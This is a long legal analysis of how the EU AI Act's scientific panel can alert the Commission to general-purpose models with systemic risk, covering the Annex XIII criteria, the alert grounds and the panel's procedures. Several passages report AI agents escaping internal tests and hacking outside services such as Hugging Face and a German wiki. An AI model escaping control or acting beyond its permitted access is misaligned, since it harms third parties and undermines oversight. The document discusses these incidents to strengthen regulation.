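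Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days of its lag accumulated after that. A model's lag therefore grows while the Commission considers its case, and a provider may argue that a model equivalent to the frontier when the panel sent its alert was no longer equivalent when the Commission decided.

The choice of index matters too. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported in October that Artificial Analysis had given Kimi 55 points on another of its indexes, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. On that measure Kimi was one of the most advanced models, so the Commission could reasonably have found that it had high-impact capabilities.

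Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 study for Epoch AI, found that the best of them, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed frontier models had reached six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had put the average lag in general capability at four months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a smaller gap in cybersecurity than Barry did. It puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025.

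Public benchmarks may overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that public benchmark questions end up in training data. An alert based only on public scores would be open to this objection, so the panel should include some private tests if it can.

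All these comparisons use released models, though the leading labs have better ones in-house. This probably doesn't matter legally, because unreleased models fall outside the Act's definition. The Commission should therefore compare a model with released ones.

### Business users and end-users

The sixth criterion is whether a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The Act presumes that a model meets this criterion once 10,000 or more registered business users based in the EU have access to it.

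This presumption is much weaker than the one based on compute, which determines a model's status unless the provider rebuts it. A model with 10,000 business users meets one of seven criteria, but the Commission still has to decide whether its capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities.

The count of registered business users can overstate or understate a model's reach. It is based on availability, so it seems to include a company that opened an account and never used it, but it leaves out one that downloaded the weights anonymously and so never registered. The Act doesn't define a business user, so a freelance translator and a bank with 50,000 staff might each count as one.

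The seventh criterion, the number of registered end-users, sets no threshold and creates no presumption. It also doesn't specify that the users must be in the EU, though that is the natural reading. Registrations include dormant accounts, and people often register for a product such as ChatGPT that runs on several models, so the number of accounts may be a poor measure of how many people use any one model.

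Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a better measure in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another Joint Research Centre study. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Reading an article that an AI wrote doesn't count, because otherwise nearly every internet user would be included in the reach of every major model.

They conclude that outsiders can't measure how many people in the EU use a model in a given month. Downloads, likes and search traffic show only that a model is popular, and surveys fail because most people don't know which model they are using. The companies that host models do know, or could easily find out. But an open-weight model may have many hosts, and its developer may see only a small part of the total use.

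Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that hosts report each month how many registered users, unregistered visitors (counted by IP address) and API customers sent a model more than a set number of requests. An API lets other software use the model directly, so one API customer may be a company serving thousands of people. Such a company would also report its own users. The authorities would then add up the figures for each model. Only hosts with thousands of users would have to report, and reach would become relevant to systemic risk at perhaps millions of users. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to require such reports.

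A threshold of millions of users is much higher than one of 10,000 businesses, although the units differ. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias. A model that slants its answers on politics or repeats stereotypes has little effect on any one person but could gradually shift opinion across a society, even if the model isn't especially capable. They think such harms are less severe than those from frontier capabilities but are almost certainly already happening.

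### How the criteria combine

Annex XIII requires the Commission to take all seven criteria into account but gives them no weights. Recital 111 calls for "an overall assessment". On the most natural reading, no single criterion is necessary or sufficient, and the Commission can designate a model that is strong on some and weak on others as long as it explains why.

A provider would prefer to treat high capability as a precondition for designation, citing Article 3's definition of systemic risk and the statement in recital 111 that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". On this view, the first five criteria are evidence of capability, and the number of users matters only once the Commission has shown that the model is capable enough, so a widely used but mediocre model could never be designated.

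The opposite view is that either capability or reach is enough. The "or" in Article 51(1)(b) supports this view, and so does the presumption, which would have little purpose if the number of business users never affected the decision. But if reaching 10,000 businesses were enough by itself, the Commission could designate many ordinary models, which seem far from the most advanced models the legislators had in mind. The Commission would also have to explain why a model with 10,000 business users has an impact equivalent to that of models with vastly more.

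The text best supports an overall assessment. Under that reading, reach could still decide a close case, and enormous reach could perhaps decide a case by itself. The Commission could reduce its legal risk by relying on capability wherever it can and using reach as additional support.

### Assessing Model M

Suppose that M reads and writes only text, that its provider has published the number of business users, and that nobody has tested it independently. The seven criteria then give this result:

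| Criterion | Finding for M | Effect on the case for designation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 40 billion active | Neutral |
| (b) Data | 15 trillion tokens | Neutral |
| (c) Compute | 3.6 × 10^24 operations | Against |
| (d) Modalities | Text only | Slightly against |
| (e) Benchmarks | Not yet known | Could decide the case |
| (f) Business users | 12,000 in the EU | For |
| (g) End-users | Unknown | None yet |

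M's active parameter count is not far below Ergo's 55 billion, so its size doesn't rule out strong capabilities. M was trained on an ordinary amount of data for its size, with 375 tokens for each active parameter. That is about 19 times the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that the "Chinchilla" research of 2022 found optimal, and Epoch AI reported in 2025 that recent open-weight models were at about 20 times that optimum. This ratio doesn't measure the quality of the data, which could be the most important thing about M if a stronger model wrote much of it.

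M's compute is 36% of the threshold, which is evidence against designation. But DeepSeek-V3 used slightly less compute and still came fifth of the 33 models in the Joint Research Centre's example, just ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That was in early 2025, and a model trained the same way would be far behind now. The example shows, though, that a model trained with about as much compute as M can be close to the frontier if its developer's methods are good enough for the time.

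M has 12,000 registered business users, 20% above the Annex's threshold for presuming a high market impact. The provider could try to show that many of those accounts are inactive, but it would need to exclude more than 2,000 of them from the count to escape the presumption. Even then, the Commission could find that M's impact is high.

The benchmarks therefore matter most. If M were level with Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed model, the case for designation would be strong on almost any reading, since M would have both near-frontier capabilities and presumed market impact. If M were at Ergo's level, six months behind, the Commission could decide either way. To designate M, it would have to argue that "the most advanced models" include those of six months ago, or use the looser comparison with models over the threshold.

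If M were well over a year behind, its number of business users would be the only evidence for designation, unless the Commission adopted the looser comparison. The provider would argue that 12,000 businesses using a middling model don't amount to an impact equivalent to the frontier's, and it would probably be right. The panel should therefore test M before sending an alert, which it can do without the provider's help because M's weights are public.

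### The power to amend Annex XIII

Article 52(4) allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend Annex XIII "by specifying and updating the criteria". As far as is publicly known, it has not done so. Using this power is optional, whereas the Commission must use its power over the compute threshold when necessary.

The Commission could use this power to name benchmarks and a reference model, specify which parameters count, or set a threshold for end-users. It could also replace the count of registered business users with a measure closer to monthly use, as Röttger and colleagues suggest, though it might need a separate legal basis to make hosts report the figures. It is less clear whether the Commission could drop a criterion or make one decisive, since "specifying and updating" suggests refining the legislators' list. More precise criteria would also help the scientific panel, which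 now has to guess how much capability or reach the Commission will consider enough.

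## The two grounds for an alert

Under Article 90(1), the scientific panel can send an alert only if it has "reason to suspect" that at least one of two grounds applies. The risk ground, in point (a), is that the model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The classification ground, in point (b), is that the model "meets the conditions referred to in Article 51" for systemic-risk status.

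The risk ground is about the harm a model could do, and the classification ground is about how it compares with other models. A model can meet one ground without meeting the other. For example, a model trained with ten times the threshold compute may never have hurt anyone, while a much weaker one may be unusually good at something dangerous.

### Reason to suspect

The Act doesn't define "reason to suspect", but it is clearly a low standard. The panel needs facts that would lead an informed person to take a possible risk seriously, but it doesn't have to show that the model probably poses one.

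EU competition law offers a rough comparison. The EU courts expect the Commission to have reasonably serious evidence of a breach before it carries out a surprise inspection of a company, though much less than it would need to prove the breach. An alert is less intrusive than an inspection, so the standard for alerts should, if anything, be lower.

Suppose outside researchers estimate that a closed model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, and that such estimates can be up to twice the true figure. The true figure is then between 6 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25. If the error is uniform on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 26% chance that the model is over the compute threshold. The panel couldn't say that the model is probably over, but it would surely have reason to suspect it. If the estimate were 1.02 × 10^25, the chance would be about 3%, and the panel would need other evidence.

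The Act sets higher standards for actions with greater consequences. The Commission can ask a provider to implement mitigation measures under Article 93 only if the Commission's evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. A higher standard for alerts would often require the panel to already have the evidence that it wants the Commission to obtain, because the panel has no direct access to a provider's records. A provider might still complain that an alert based on mere suspicion could damage its reputation.

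### Concrete identifiable risk at Union level

Article 3 defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An unlikely but catastrophic harm can therefore count, and the harm doesn't have to have happened yet.

The better view is that a model can be the subject of an alert under the risk ground even if it lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act ties systemic risk to those capabilities, but the risk ground doesn't use the word "systemic". If it covered only systemic risk as the Act defines it, nearly every model that fell under it would also meet the classification ground, and the legislators would have had little reason to write both. A provider could still argue that an alert requires high-impact capabilities, because the title of Article 90 does use the word "systemic".

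A "concrete" risk is more specific than a category of harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports the Commission's list of large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address, including hacking, manipulation, people losing control of an AI, and incidents involving chemical or biological agents. The panel could start from this list, but it would have to explain how a particular model might cause one of these harms. For example, an alert that Model M "could help hackers" would be too vague, but the risk would be concrete if M broke into a billing program used by hospitals in nine EU countries in seven of ten tests.

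General trends don't qualify either. In October 2026 the panel met Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the experts warned that leading labs were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported. They also said that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. To turn these warnings into an alert, the panel would have to pick a model and describe what it might do.

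The risk must also be "identifiable". The European Commission's text of recital 163 says "concrete and identifiable", which suggests two separate requirements. Presumably the panel must be able to name the harm and trace it to the model. Tracing is difficult when many models have the same skill. If five other open-weight models could break into the hospital program just as easily, M's provider would argue that M adds nothing to the danger. If that argument worked, the other five providers could use it too, and nobody could send an alert about any of the models. Article 90 requires only that the model "poses" the risk, so the panel shouldn't have to show that M is the only one that does. The other models are more relevant to what the Commission should do next.

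The Act also doesn't define "at Union level" or set a minimum number of countries or people. The natural reading is that the harm could affect several member states or the EU market as a whole, wherever it starts. That is easy to show for most general-purpose models, since companies across the EU can use them, but it would be harder for a model built for one language and used almost entirely in one country.

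This ground can also cover dangerous behaviour that providers don't have to report. Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents, which by definition involve actual harm. In September 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* described how OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki, though nobody had shown any measurable harm. It noted that there is no obvious reporting deadline when a model behaves in unintended ways and nothing concrete follows. Under the risk ground, the panel can act on such behaviour if it has reason to suspect that a future incident would be worse.

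### The conditions of Article 51

A model meets Article 51 if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission has designated it. Read literally, the classification ground is therefore circular for a model that is below the threshold and not at the frontier, because such a model meets Article 51 only once the Commission has designated it, and by then an alert is unnecessary. The recitals suggest a broader reading. Recital 163 refers to a model that meets the criteria that "would lead to" classification, and recital 113, on Mishcon de Reya's site, refers to models that "should possibly be classified". So the panel can use this ground when it suspects that a model would qualify if the Commission examined it.

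On this ground, the panel can rely on a compute estimate, or on benchmark results and other evidence under Annex XIII, without evidence that the model is dangerous. It doesn't have to settle how close to the frontier a model must be for its capabilities to count as "equivalent". If the Commission could reasonably accept either a strict or a looser reading, and the model qualifies on the looser one, the panel has reason to suspect that the model should be classified as posing systemic risk.

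The ground also covers models that the Commission already knows about. For example, if a provider persuaded the Commission that its model posed no systemic risk, and the panel later obtained much better benchmark results for the model, the panel could send an alert about it.

### What an alert must contain

Under Article 90(3), an alert must be "duly reasoned" and contain at least the provider's point of contact, a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and any other information the panel considers relevant. That other information can include material the panel gathered itself, such as test results.

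The legislators seem to have adapted this from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Under its Article 65, a national regulator with "reason to suspect" that a very large platform has broken the rules may ask the Commission "to assess the matter". The request must be duly reasoned and give the platform's point of contact, the facts and reasons, and any other relevant information. Much of Article 90 repeats this almost word for word.

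The borrowing from the Digital Services Act probably explains an oddity in the official text of Article 90(3), which requires the panel to give a point of contact for the provider of the model "with systemic risk" concerned. Read literally, this would limit alerts to models that already have that status, leaving the classification ground with almost no purpose. The equivalent phrase causes no trouble in the Digital Services Act, because the Commission has already designated every very large platform. The AI Act's drafters appear to have replaced the platform with a systemic-risk model and overlooked that an alert might be about whether a model should have that status.

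The contact requirement can also be a practical obstacle. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to have a point of contact, but the AI Act has no general equivalent for model providers. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, though open-source providers are exempt unless their models have systemic risk. The contact requirement is easy to meet for a large company, but if a developer uploaded its weights under a pseudonym, the panel may have only an account on the site that hosts them.

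The panel doesn't expressly have to name the ground for its alert, whereas a national regulator must identify the provisions it thinks a platform has broken. In practice the panel should name its ground, because the choice may affect what the Commission can do with the alert.

### The mismatch with Article 52(4)

Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model, on the basis of Annex XIII, either ex officio or following an alert "pursuant to Article 90(1), point (a)". Point (a) is the risk ground. On its face, then, an alert that a model should be classified as a systemic risk can't lead to designation under Article 52(4), while an alert about a concrete risk can. Other provisions point in different directions:

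| Provision | Subject | Ground for the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51(1)(b) | Classification by Commission decision | Either |
| Article 52(1) | Designation of a model that nobody notified | Alerts not mentioned |
| Article 52(4) | Designation under Annex XIII | Risk ground only |
| Article 92(1)(b) | Evaluation of models with systemic risk | Risk ground "in particular" |
| Recital 113 | Finding models to designate | Classification ground |

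The negotiators don't seem to have published a reason for limiting Article 52(4) to the risk ground. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models and no scientific panel. Both came out of closed negotiations between the Parliament, the member states and the Commission, which ended in a political agreement in December 2023. The limit was already in the compromise text that the member states endorsed in February 2024, when the alert article was still numbered 68h, so it didn't result from the later renumbering.

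A drafting error is still the most likely explanation. It would be strange if the ground that concerns classification were the only one that couldn't lead to it, and recital 113 describes alerts as a way to find models that should be classified. The same reference to point (a) makes sense in Article 92, which concerns investigating the risks of models that already have the status. Somebody may have reused it in Article 52 without noticing that it doesn't fit there. If so, the panel can choose whichever ground suits its evidence. But a court may be reluctant to ignore such a specific reference, and the legislators didn't change it when they amended other parts of the Act in July 2026.

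The limit could also plausibly be deliberate. A model with high-impact capabilities has systemic-risk status by law, with no need for an Annex XIII assessment. If its provider hasn't notified the Commission, the Commission can designate the model under Article 52(1) once it becomes aware of it, for example through a classification alert. The panel would then use the classification ground for models that already have high-impact capabilities, and the risk ground for models that don't but are dangerous enough to deserve the status anyway. On this reading, the panel would have to show a concrete risk whenever it wanted an alert to lead to the designation of a model like M.

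The weakness of this theory is that the limit would protect nobody, because the Commission can designate any model ex officio. Even if it could not act "following" a classification alert, it could read the alert, check the facts and designate the model on its own initiative.

For the same reason, the mismatch may not matter much, whatever its origin. A provider could argue in court that the Commission had relied on the wrong kind of alert. But the EU courts generally treat an error about a measure's legal basis as only a formal defect if it didn't affect the content or the procedure. The Commission could avoid the argument by stating in its decision that it was acting ex officio.

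The panel should therefore choose its ground according to its evidence, and use both grounds when the facts support both. If it uses only the classification ground for a model below the compute threshold, it gives a reluctant Commission a technical excuse not to act and the provider an extra argument. If it uses only the risk ground, the Commission must still apply the Annex XIII criteria, which are mostly about capability and reach. Evidence that a model is dangerous doesn't show that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. An alert meant to lead to designation should therefore include evidence on the criteria, whichever ground it uses.

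### Model M and a model that nobody notified

The right ground for M depends on tests nobody has run. If the panel tested M and found it about three months behind the best closed model, the classification ground would be easy to meet. If M were six months behind, the panel could still use that ground, because it needs only reason to suspect that M qualifies. The Commission would have the harder job of deciding whether M is equivalent.

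Suppose M is 18 months behind the frontier in general but can break into the hospital program. The panel would have a strong case on the risk ground but a weak one on the classification ground. It could send a valid alert, and Article 52(4) would then allow the Commission to designate M. But the Commission would have to justify designating a mediocre model based on one dangerous skill and 12,000 business users. Its best argument would be that the hospital tests are evaluations, which Annex XIII covers, and that they show an unusual degree of autonomy. M's provider would reply that the Act concerns high-impact capabilities in general, and I don't think a court would obviously side with the Commission.

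A model over the threshold is a much easier case. If it isn't on the Commission's list of systemic-risk models, the panel can use the classification ground with little more than a compute estimate. The mismatch with Article 52(4) doesn't matter here, because the Commission has a separate power under Article 52(1). The provider might eventually show that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, perhaps because it is two years old and far behind newer models. The panel doesn't have to anticipate that defence, though a sensible panel would hesitate to use its first alert on an obsolete model.

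Being over the threshold isn't a concrete risk in itself, so the risk ground would add nothing here unless the panel also knew of a specific danger.

### Harm during testing, before release

Both grounds require a "general-purpose AI model", and the definition of that term excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The panel can't send an alert about an unreleased model if the Act doesn't cover it. This may prevent an alert even after an event that the panel could otherwise use as evidence of a concrete risk. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

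Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

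The main support for this view is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development activity before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, concludes that the incident probably fell outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased, the test was internal, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to models on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, adds that the definition of a provider also depends on placing a model on the market. A company that never releases a model may therefore not be its "provider" under the Act.

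*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission takes a broader view. It told Tech Policy Press that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower version, saying that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU.

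The Commission's conduct fits the broader view. Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that hosts software packages. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office asked in its first formal requests for information whether providers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

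Article 2(8) of the AI Act doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how this applies to a model that escapes. I think the provision helps the Commission very little. Article 3 defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That describes a planned trial, and OpenAI did not plan to test a model on Hugging Face's servers.

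According to Recital 97, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", and the definition should leave out models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. If a company also uses an unreleased model to write its production code, research isn't the model's sole purpose. But a model that a company only tests still seems to be exempt.

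Article 52 also shows that at least one duty applies before release, because a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. The critics can answer that this duty makes sense only if the developer intends to release the model later. Finally, the Commission could argue that Article 2(8) exempts an activity, and that attacking another company's servers isn't research. A lab would reply that the attack happened during an evaluation, which is exactly the activity that the legislators exempted.

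Whether the Act's duties apply to an escaped model may vary from one incident to the next. Herbosch (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that companies may not have to report future ones. When the escaped model is an early version of one that the company later sells, the Commission has a good case that the duties already applied during testing. Its case is weakest for a model that the company never meant to release. According to The Next Web, OpenAI described the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach as an internal research model that it never released. If a model already on the market also took part, the provider's duties for that model would apply regardless of the other model's status.

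No court has ruled on any of this. Soares quotes the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, who calls the Act "product legislation" and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of the incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents that occur in testing before release. He contrasts AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

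The panel could avoid this dispute by sending its alert about a model that the same company has already released, using the incident as evidence. If the two models share a base model or much of their training, an escape by the unreleased one is a reason to suspect that the released one would behave similarly if it had the same tools and the same safeguards were removed. The company would say that the released model has extra protections, which may be true, so the panel would need to test that model or explain why the protections might fail. This would be easier for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove many of the protections.

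## How the panel prepares and adopts an alert

A member of the scientific panel who wants to send an alert has to collect evidence and persuade at least 30 colleagues. The procedure is in the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/454, which lets members start work without permission but gives the Commission's staff a say over most of the help they might need. With 60 members in office, these are the main steps:

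| Step | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Start preparing an alert | Only the members who prepare it |
| Hold a hearing | Three members, then the chair |
| Obtain a provider's documents | An appointed rapporteur, 20 members, the AI Office and the Commission |
| Adopt the alert | 31 members |

### The members

According to the European Commission's page about the panel, its 60 members, appointed on 1 June 2026, include at least one national of every EU country, Iceland and Norway, and no more than three from any country. Eleven members, including two each from Canada, the UK and the US, come from outside the European Economic Area; the rules allow up to 12. The members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

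The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to have expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation, cyberattacks and measuring training compute. Some panel members have already worked on the questions that an alert would raise. Marius Hobbhahn and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, for example, each co-wrote a Joint Research Centre study on classifying models.

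### Starting work

Article 7(2) of the Implementing Regulation allows members to prepare alerts "at any time" on their own initiative. It sets no minimum number of members, so one can presumably begin alone. The AI Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes, so the Commission can't order them to stop.

The Commission doesn't have to pay panel members for an alert they start themselves. Under Article 9, a member receives a fee only if the Commission has appointed the member to lead or contribute to a task that the AI Office requested. The Commission will reimburse travel, within its budget, but the Regulation doesn't provide any money for testing models.

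Most panel members have full-time jobs elsewhere, usually at universities, so they would have to prepare an alert in their spare time or persuade their employers to support the work. This probably matters more for some alerts than for others. A compute estimate for an open-weight model may take an afternoon. Testing whether Model M can break into a hospital billing program could take several people weeks, because they would have to build a safe copy of the program, run the model against it many times and check the results.

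The members could partly avoid the problem if the AI Office asked them for advice on how to classify a model. That work would be paid, and the Regulation does not stop the members from using what they learn in an alert, though it limits their use of confidential documents. But this works only for models the AI Office is already interested in, and alerts are most useful for other models.

### Who appoints a rapporteur

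A rapporteur is the panel member who leads a task, usually with two contributors. Members can write an alert or put it to a vote without a rapporteur, but only a rapporteur can ask the AI Office for a provider's documents.

The texts disagree about who makes the appointment:

| Text | Who appoints the rapporteur |
|---|---|
| Article 7(2) of the Implementing Regulation | The Commission, after consulting the chair |
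| Article 15(2) of the same Regulation | The Secretariat |
| Recital 6 of the same Regulation | The chair and the Secretariat |
| The call for applications | The Secretariat, after consulting the chair |

The call's wording is nearly the same as a passage on rapporteurs from the draft rules, quoted in *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) by the campaign group Future of Life Institute. The Commission may have copied the wording from the draft without updating it.

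The versions differ less than they seem to, because the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run the Secretariat together and both are part of the Commission. Under every version, Commission staff can block an appointment. Only the recital would make the chair a joint decision-maker, and recitals aren't binding.

The more serious problem is that under Article 7(2) the Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur but doesn't have to. Alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's tasks under Article 68(3) of the Act, so the Commission can appoint a rapporteur for an alert that members start themselves. But if they ask for one and the Commission does nothing, the Regulation doesn't require it to explain why or to answer by a set date. The AI Office has to do both if it refuses a request for a provider's documents. If the Commission didn't want the panel to see those documents, it could therefore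 block the request without giving a reason by never appointing a rapporteur to make it.

The chair could raise the matter in public, and the Commission would look bad if it repeatedly refused to appoint rapporteurs. There is no sign that it has refused so far.

### Evidence the members can gather themselves

Members can use anything public, including benchmark results, a developer's technical report, independent evaluations and press reports of incidents. They can also run their own tests. This is easy with M, because they can download the weights and test the model without telling the company. With a closed model, they have to use the same paid access as everyone else. The company can see what they ask the model and may suspend accounts that appear to be attempting cyberattacks. It may also have tested a version without safeguards, which outsiders can't obtain.

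Incidents are harder to learn about, because providers of models with systemic risk send their serious-incident reports to the AI Office, and the Implementing Regulation gives the panel no general right to read them. The AI Office may choose to tell the panel about a report. Otherwise members have to rely on the press, the companies' own publications, or people affected by the incident.

A hearing is one way to reach those people. If at least three members want one, the chair may ask the Secretariat to organise it, but doesn't have to. For an alert about M, the members might invite the hospitals that use the billing program, security researchers who have tested M, and companies that host it. The hosts could be especially helpful because they know how many people use M, which the panel doesn't. The Regulation doesn't oblige anyone to attend or to answer.

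The Future of Life Institute wanted to require the panel to consult civil society, academics and industry before every alert, because it thought narrow consultations might miss how a model's risks interact. The Commission left hearings optional. That seems sensible for alerts, because consultation takes time and three members can still ask for a hearing.

Hearings also have a drawback for alerts about a particular model, because the Secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. If the published participants were three hospitals and M's main hosting company, M's provider would probably guess that the panel was considering an alert about M. It might then fix the problem, which would be good, or prepare its defence before the panel had finished. The panel could avoid this by holding a hearing on a general theme, such as the hacking abilities of open-weight models, and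 asking about M along with several other models.

### Asking for a provider's documents

When public evidence isn't enough, the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents or information from a provider. This is the only formal way for it to obtain, for example, a closed model's training logs. The procedure in Articles 15 to 17 has five steps:

1. The Commission or the Secretariat has appointed a rapporteur for the task.
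2. At least one third of the panel's members, or 20 of 60, authorise the rapporteur to make the request.
3. The rapporteur shows that the request is necessary and proportionate. This means showing that a refusal would prevent the rapporteur from doing the task, and that the request covers no more information than the task needs.
4. The AI Office decides within two weeks, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to send to the provider.
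5. Once the provider has answered, the rapporteur submits a declaration about how the panel will use the material and keep it safe, and the AI Office gives access.

The two weeks start when the request is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. If it asks M's rapporteur a question on day 14 and the rapporteur takes a week to reply, the request would count as complete on day 21, and the AI Office would have until day 35 to answer. It could also ask again. Once it agrees, the Commission still has to issue the request and give the provider time to respond, so the panel might easily wait two or three months for its documents.

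Such a delay can weaken the case for an alert, because the frontier may advance while the panel waits. If the panel suspects that a model has high-impact capabilities because it is only two months behind the frontier, the model could be five months behind after a three-month wait.

The necessity test is also hard to meet. To send an alert, the panel needs only reason to suspect a risk, or to suspect that a model qualifies for systemic-risk status. If the members already have that much evidence, the AI Office could reply that they can send the alert without the documents. If they have much less, it could object that demanding a company's confidential records on a hunch is disproportionate. A rapporteur therefore needs a case where the evidence falls between these two levels.

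An alert has to be "duly reasoned", and a panel that checks its facts first will do less harm to a provider that turns out to be innocent. Suppose the members estimate that a closed model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the threshold. They know that the developer used a lot of private synthetic data, but not how much. Asking only for the compute used to generate that data would be a small request, and the answer could determine whether to send an alert. A request for all the company's training logs would be much harder to defend.

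If the AI Office refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. It must also report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it has received and what it decided, so national governments can see a pattern of refusals, though the public may not. The panel has no right of appeal under the Regulation, but it can still send the alert without the documents and explain there what it asked for and why it didn't get it.

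The panel can also get questions to a company less formally, by contributing them to the AI Office's requests for information. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it did this for requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The Commission doesn't mention a rapporteur or a vote. This route is faster than the one in Articles 15 to 17, but the AI Office decides which questions to send and receives the answers, so the panel would need its cooperation to read them.

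### What members can do with confidential material

Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read a provider's documents, and only for a limited time, which the AI Office can extend for a good reason. The Future of Life Institute had asked for access to last as long as the task required plus 30 days, but the final Regulation doesn't set a period. The AI Office can also withhold documents that a provider has already handed over if it has grounds to expect a problem with data security or confidentiality.

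The rapporteur must promise to use the material only for the purpose stated in the request. If the panel obtained M's training records to advise on evaluation methods, it couldn't simply reuse them in an alert. A careful rapporteur would therefore mention an alert in the original request if one seemed likely.

The restrictions also affect the vote. Under Article 7(2), a task has a rapporteur and two contributors, so three people would normally see the documents. Even if all three voted for the alert, at least 28 of the 31 votes it needs would have to come from members who hadn't seen the main evidence. The Regulation doesn't specify how much the three may tell the others. They could probably say, for example, that training compute was well over the threshold without giving the figures. The other members would have to decide whether to trust their colleagues' judgement.

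Sending the evidence to the AI Office is easier, because the Office already has the documents. But members can also have confidential information from elsewhere, such as earlier work testing a company's model under a non-disclosure agreement. The Regulation doesn't release them from such agreements, so a member may know that a model is dangerous but be unable to explain the danger to the rest of the panel.

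A member who breaches confidentiality can be sued under ordinary law in some cases, and the Commission can dismiss the member from the panel. The Regulation allows dismissal only if a member resigns or no longer meets the conditions on independence and confidentiality. The European Commission's call for applications also allows dismissal of members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively". That standard is vague, and the Commission, which would apply it, also receives the panel's warnings. A dismissed member could argue that only the Regulation's grounds count, since the call can't override the Regulation.

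### The vote

Article 18(1) requires "at least a simple majority of the members" to adopt an alert. The majority is of all members, so abstaining or not voting has the same effect as voting against. On a panel of 60, an alert needs 31 votes, which is 69% of participants if 45 members take part and 89% if 35 do. Thirty members can block an alert by not voting.

The 2024 draft required a qualified majority, meaning a share above one half, to adopt an alert. The Future of Life Institute objected that this was unnecessarily high, because an alert doesn't automatically lead to designation, and that it would slow the panel down while models were growing quickly. The Commission lowered the threshold in the final text. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported that the final act also differed significantly from the draft on conflicts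 of interest, internal procedures and transparency.

The Commission requires a majority because an alert can have serious implications for a provider, according to recital 10 of the Regulation. This is a fair concern, since a company could lose customers over a leaked alert even if the Commission took no action. A majority also makes the alert more persuasive, because 31 experts from many countries are harder to dismiss than three.

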